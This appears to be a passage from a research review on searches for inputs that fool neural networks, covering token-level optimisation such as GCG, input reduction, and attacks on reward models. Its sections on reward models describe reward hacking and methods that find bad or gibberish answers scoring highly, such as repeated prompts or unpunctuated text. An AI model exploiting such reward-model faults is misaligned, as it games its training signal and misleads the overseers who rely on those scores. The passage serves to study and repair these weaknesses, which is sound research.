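The search needs the same query budget before and after retraining, and that budget must be large enough for it to succeed on the original network. The best comparison plots confidence against the number of queries for both networks. If the retrained network reaches 95% confidence after ten times as many queries, retraining has made fooling images harder to find but has not removed them. The MNIST results are a reason to repeat the whole cycle of searching and retraining several times, with new random seeds, before reporting a drop in confidence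 as a success.

Researchers should compare the repaired network's accuracy on ordinary data with that of the best ordinary network available for the task, as well as one of the same design. They should also report how many ordinary images the repaired network puts in the fooling class or classifies with low confidence, because overall accuracy can hide a large loss in a few classes that resemble the training outliers.

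## Applying the method to language, vision-language and reward models

Language models take in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A search over images can adjust pixel values in thousands of tiny steps, but a search over text has to swap one token for another, and a single swap may change the meaning of the whole sentence.

### Searching over tokens

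The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. The output changes smoothly with the embeddings, so a program can optimise them by following the gradient, as it would with pixels. It must then replace each optimised embedding with that of a real token. The nearest token's embedding may be far away, whereas rounding an image moves each value by at most half a grey level. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that the activation can be low after this replacement.

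A common alternative keeps to real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to try. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the embeddings of tokens $a$ and $b$, and $g$ is the gradient of the objective at one position in the text, swapping $a$ for $b$ there changes the objective by roughly

$$(E_b - E_a) \cdot g .$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) samples swaps from those with the best estimates, runs the network on each resulting text and keeps the text that scores best. The estimate is often poor because a swap is a large change.

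In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested the estimate on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They searched for text that excites particular features, which are directions in the network's activations. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, those ranked higher improved the text hardly more often than those ranked lower, but they produced more of the largest improvements. Starting from text written by a language model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Runs from the same starting text also differed, with a median spread of 20% of the feature's highest activation in a text dataset.

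A program can try every possible text if the texts are very short. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives 128,000 one-token texts and about 16 billion two-token texts, but about $10^{61}$ twelve-token texts, which is too many to try.

### Fluency as the constraint

Low spatial frequency has no direct counterpart in text, because token numbers are arbitrary labels and there is nothing to smooth. Researchers often restrict the search by fluency instead, meaning how probable the text is under a language model. Thompson and colleagues maximise

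$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $f$ is the quantity of interest, $n$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ sets the weight of fluency. Their program searches with several values of $\lambda$ at once, since the best balance varies with the target.

In one experiment, researchers searched for 12-token texts that would lead the model Pythia-12B to predict "dog" next but did not contain the word itself. The table shows how far the logit for "dog" exceeded the next highest. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is, and a value of 121 is one standard deviation above the average for ordinary passages of this length.

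| Logit lead of "dog" | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 |
| 0.97 | 91 |
| 3.24 | 208 |
| 4.57 | 6,718 |
| 4.62 | 18,840 |

The text in the second row, "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", is nearly readable, and "dog" is a reasonable next word. The text in the last row is mostly fragments of code. With a lead of 3.24, the probability of "dog" is at most 96%, and with a lead of 4.62 it is at most 99%, so the text loses nearly all its fluency over the last few percentage points.

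It is less clear that fluency makes the results easier to interpret. When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, stronger penalties lowered the activations. Three raters, one of whom co-wrote the paper, judged how clearly the texts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. A moderate penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. Texts that activated a feature more strongly than anything in the dataset were mostly easy to interpret, even without a penalty. This may be because every token is already a piece of real language, so the search can't produce anything like visual noise.

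Fluency may still help in choosing where to start. Cardoso and colleagues' method begins with text that is probable under the model and adds a penalty only later. Its results got higher ratings than GCG's. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of search, also includes fluency in the task.

### Deleting words

The simplest text search only removes words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, called this input reduction. They defined a word's importance as the drop in confidence when it is missing,

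$$P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. Their program estimated this from the gradient, deleted one of the least important words and repeated the process for as long as the network's answer stayed the same.

One network, given a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla, correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the single word "did", the network gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Across three tasks, the reduced texts averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. With the reduced texts, people's score on questions about paragraphs fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 76.1% to 40.6%.

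Feng and colleagues compare the reduced texts to fooling images, but only part of the input had become nonsense. The network still had the whole paragraph and had to choose its answer from it. Its confidence did not fall when the question disappeared, which is a serious fault, but this does not show that the network ignores questions. For example, after the program deleted "Broncos" from a question about where the team had practised for the Super Bowl, the network still answered correctly, although the paragraph also gave the Panthers' practice site. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" and checking whether the answer changes would test whether the network uses the team's name.

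The remaining words may also carry real information about the answer. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a network of a different design gave the same answer as the original network on 81.3% of 150 reduced inputs. Feng and colleagues attribute most of their results to poor uncertainty estimates, but they also cite a finding that the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the label in this dataset. Two networks trained on the same data could both have learned such clues.

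To fix this, they trained the networks further to spread their probabilities evenly on reduced texts, then ran the reduction again. For the paragraph task, the average reduced question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and people's score on reduced questions rose to 51.6. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. Training on randomly shortened texts did not help, just as training on unoptimised noise did little to protect most of Hein and colleagues' image classifiers from a search.

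Recent work applies the same idea to large language models, mainly to save computation. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) looks for the shortest natural-language prompt that preserves a model's output, and describes this as finding classes of equivalent prompts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts that contain worked examples, removing 65.3% of the characters on average without changing the content of the output. It attributes the differences between models mainly to size, since two models with 70 billion parameters or slightly more tolerated the largest cuts. But a 24-billion-parameter model tolerated smaller cuts than an 8-billion-parameter one, so size can't be the whole explanation. Tolerating these cuts isn't a sign of a fault in the models, because a person might also need only one of several worked examples.

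### Reward models as a target

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people have marked the better one. Training usually treats the difference between the two scores as a logit:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,A)-R(x,B))}}$$

Here $R(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$. Only differences between scores matter, so a high score means little until we compare it with the score of a good answer to the same prompt.

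Developers then train a language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This training is itself a search for inputs that the reward model scores highly. Fooling images turn up mainly when someone looks for them, but bad answers can get high scores in normal use, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Scoring every one-word answer

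Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten reward models to score single-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models derived from Llama and 256,000 for those derived from Gemma. An exhaustive search can't get stuck at a local maximum. It also gives every score between the extremes, so researchers don't have to infer the rest of the function from its highest point.

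Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one derived from Gemma ranked "LOVE" near the top and gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. The one derived from Llama ranked "freedom" first and put mostly fragments of code at the bottom. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals".

Christian and colleagues took their human baseline from a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The reward models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with each other. People ranked "Black people" around 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that such terms appear too often in the rejected answers in the training data. Small differences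 in rank mean little, because the website's users are not a representative sample and also saw pictures, but the difference for "Black people" is very large.

They also report that reward models favour common words, but the evidence is mixed. When the question asked for the "best" thing, common words scored higher in all ten models, but after the researchers accounted for how positive each word is, the effect was significant in only two. When the question asked for the "worst" thing, the effect was significant in eight.

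For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used GCG on the smallest model. "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after scored 9.45, compared with 4.56 for "LOVE" alone. Many of the best longer answers were ungrammatical. The researchers did not train a language model with any of these reward models, so it remains unclear how much of this would show up in such a model's answers.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced part of the disagreement to the language models that developers build reward models from. Across 54 versions of the question, reward models built from Llama favoured words about individual achievement, while those built from Gemma favoured words about relationships. The original language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any training on human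 preferences.

### Bad answers with high scores

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find bad answers that a reward model scores highly. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model $R_2$ as a rough check on quality. The language model learns to maximise

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

for answers $y$ that the target $R_1$ scores above an ordinary model's average. With $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, most of the pressure is towards answers that $R_2$ scores badly.

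Disagreement between two reward models is a good sign of low quality only for unusual answers. In a simulated setting, its correlation with quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the answers that Adv-RM found.

The table shows how often the target scored the bad answer above an ordinary one while a judge ranked the ordinary one higher. The human figures come from about 50 pairs per model.

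| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | Fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | High scores despite nonsense in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | High scores for text without punctuation |

The 24% stands out. Bukharin and colleagues note that language models used as judges may misjudge the same answers, and here the judge and the target both come from the Llama family. The faults seem to be specific to each reward model, since answers found using one transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

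Adv-RM's answers are still mostly readable text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed that restriction. Their attacking language model writes an answer, and a program replaces each token with another according to a fixed random table, which destroys the meaning. The reward model scores the scrambled text, and the attacking model learns from that score alone. In a second version, the program reads the attacking model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary. These are the average scores from two reward models:

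| Answers | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5 | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimised, random table | 43.78 | 14.81 |
| Optimised, other vocabulary | 33.64 | 16.86 |

The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, yet it scored all 800 answers made with the random table higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Under the preference formula, the average lead of 26.3 points implies a probability of about four in a trillion that people would prefer GPT-5's answer. Random tokens scored badly, so, as with images, being unusual was not enough to get a high score.

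In the version that used another vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens of an answer scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. The search had rewarded only complete answers, which may be why the high score depended on the full length.

These texts resemble fooling images more closely than anything else in the language literature, but ordinary training would probably not produce them. Zhang and colleagues produced them with the penalty for moving away from the original model switched off. Their scrambled answers started at an average score of −18.15, so a language model drifting towards such text would at first lose reward. The readable failures that Adv-RM found are a more realistic danger.

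### What retraining changed

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better and an Adv-RM answer marked as worse. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. No person checked the new labels, and the human judgements in the table suggest that such labels are usually but not always right.

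A language model trained with the repaired reward model stayed better than its starting point, as judged by other models, for two to three times as many training steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. In the simulated setting, its best performance improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that training could run longer before reward hacking set in. The reward model's score on RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the bad answers were too alike. The whole process took three times as much computing time as ordinary training.

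The repaired models were tested only against the kind of search that had produced their training data. Adv-RM would also miss a fault shared by both of its reward models, because it looks for answers on which they disagree. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining on gibberish to future work, so it is not yet known whether either repair would protect against the other search.

### Images that match a word

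Wybitul and colleagues studied a type of vision-language model in which an image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, one for each patch, and a language model processes these alongside the vectors for words. They wanted to know at which layer a picture of a giraffe and the word "giraffe" start to have similar representations.

They recorded the activations for a word at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average for 100 other words, which left what was distinctive about that word. Starting from plain grey, they then changed an image for 600 steps until its activations at the same layer pointed in a similar direction. Direct Ascent Synthesis, which builds images from components of many sizes, kept the search away from pure noise. They did this for over 100 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers and asked GPT-5 what each image showed. In one version of the question,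 GPT-5 got a hint about the category, such as "animal". These are the approximate shares of images it recognised at layer 1:

| Category | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Over 50% | 45% |
| Seasons | 70% | Almost none |
| Activities | 50% | 15% |
| Celebrations | 30% | Almost none |

Wybitul and colleagues argue that guessing can't explain the results with hints because most categories have dozens of possible answers. That holds for animals, but there are only four seasons, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time, and an orange tint might be enough to suggest autumn. The 70% is also based on only those four seasons. An orange tint would still be some evidence that the word and the picture share information, but much weaker than a recognisable scene. A good baseline would be how often GPT-5 answers "autumn" when shown the images made for the other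 three seasons. The result for animals is the most convincing because it hardly depends on the hint, although it is based on just ten animals.

As with Fort and Whitaker's images, the constraint probably accounts for much of the smoothness but not for the content. The method also gives more weight to the centre of the picture early in the search, which favours a single central object. Layer 1 of the language model comes after the entire image encoder, so the finding doesn't mean that a single layer is enough to recognise an animal.

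Wybitul and colleagues say that GPT-5 recognised many images that people would not easily recognise. Some images contained written words describing the concept instead of a picture of it. The researchers did not count these images, but they accounted for many of the successes without a hint for objects and cities.

A recognisable image shows that the two representations share information, but an unrecognisable one may only mean that the search failed. For instance, recognition fell almost to zero at layers 15 and 20 of Gemma. In a separate test at roughly these layers, the words "apple" and "orange" were both closer to white noise than to any photograph of either fruit when the researchers averaged over all patches, so the similarity measure was steering the search towards the wrong images. When they looked only at the best-matching patch, each word was still closer to photographs of its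 own fruit than to those of the other. A second model, InternVL 3 8B, produced recognisable animals at its middle layers as well.
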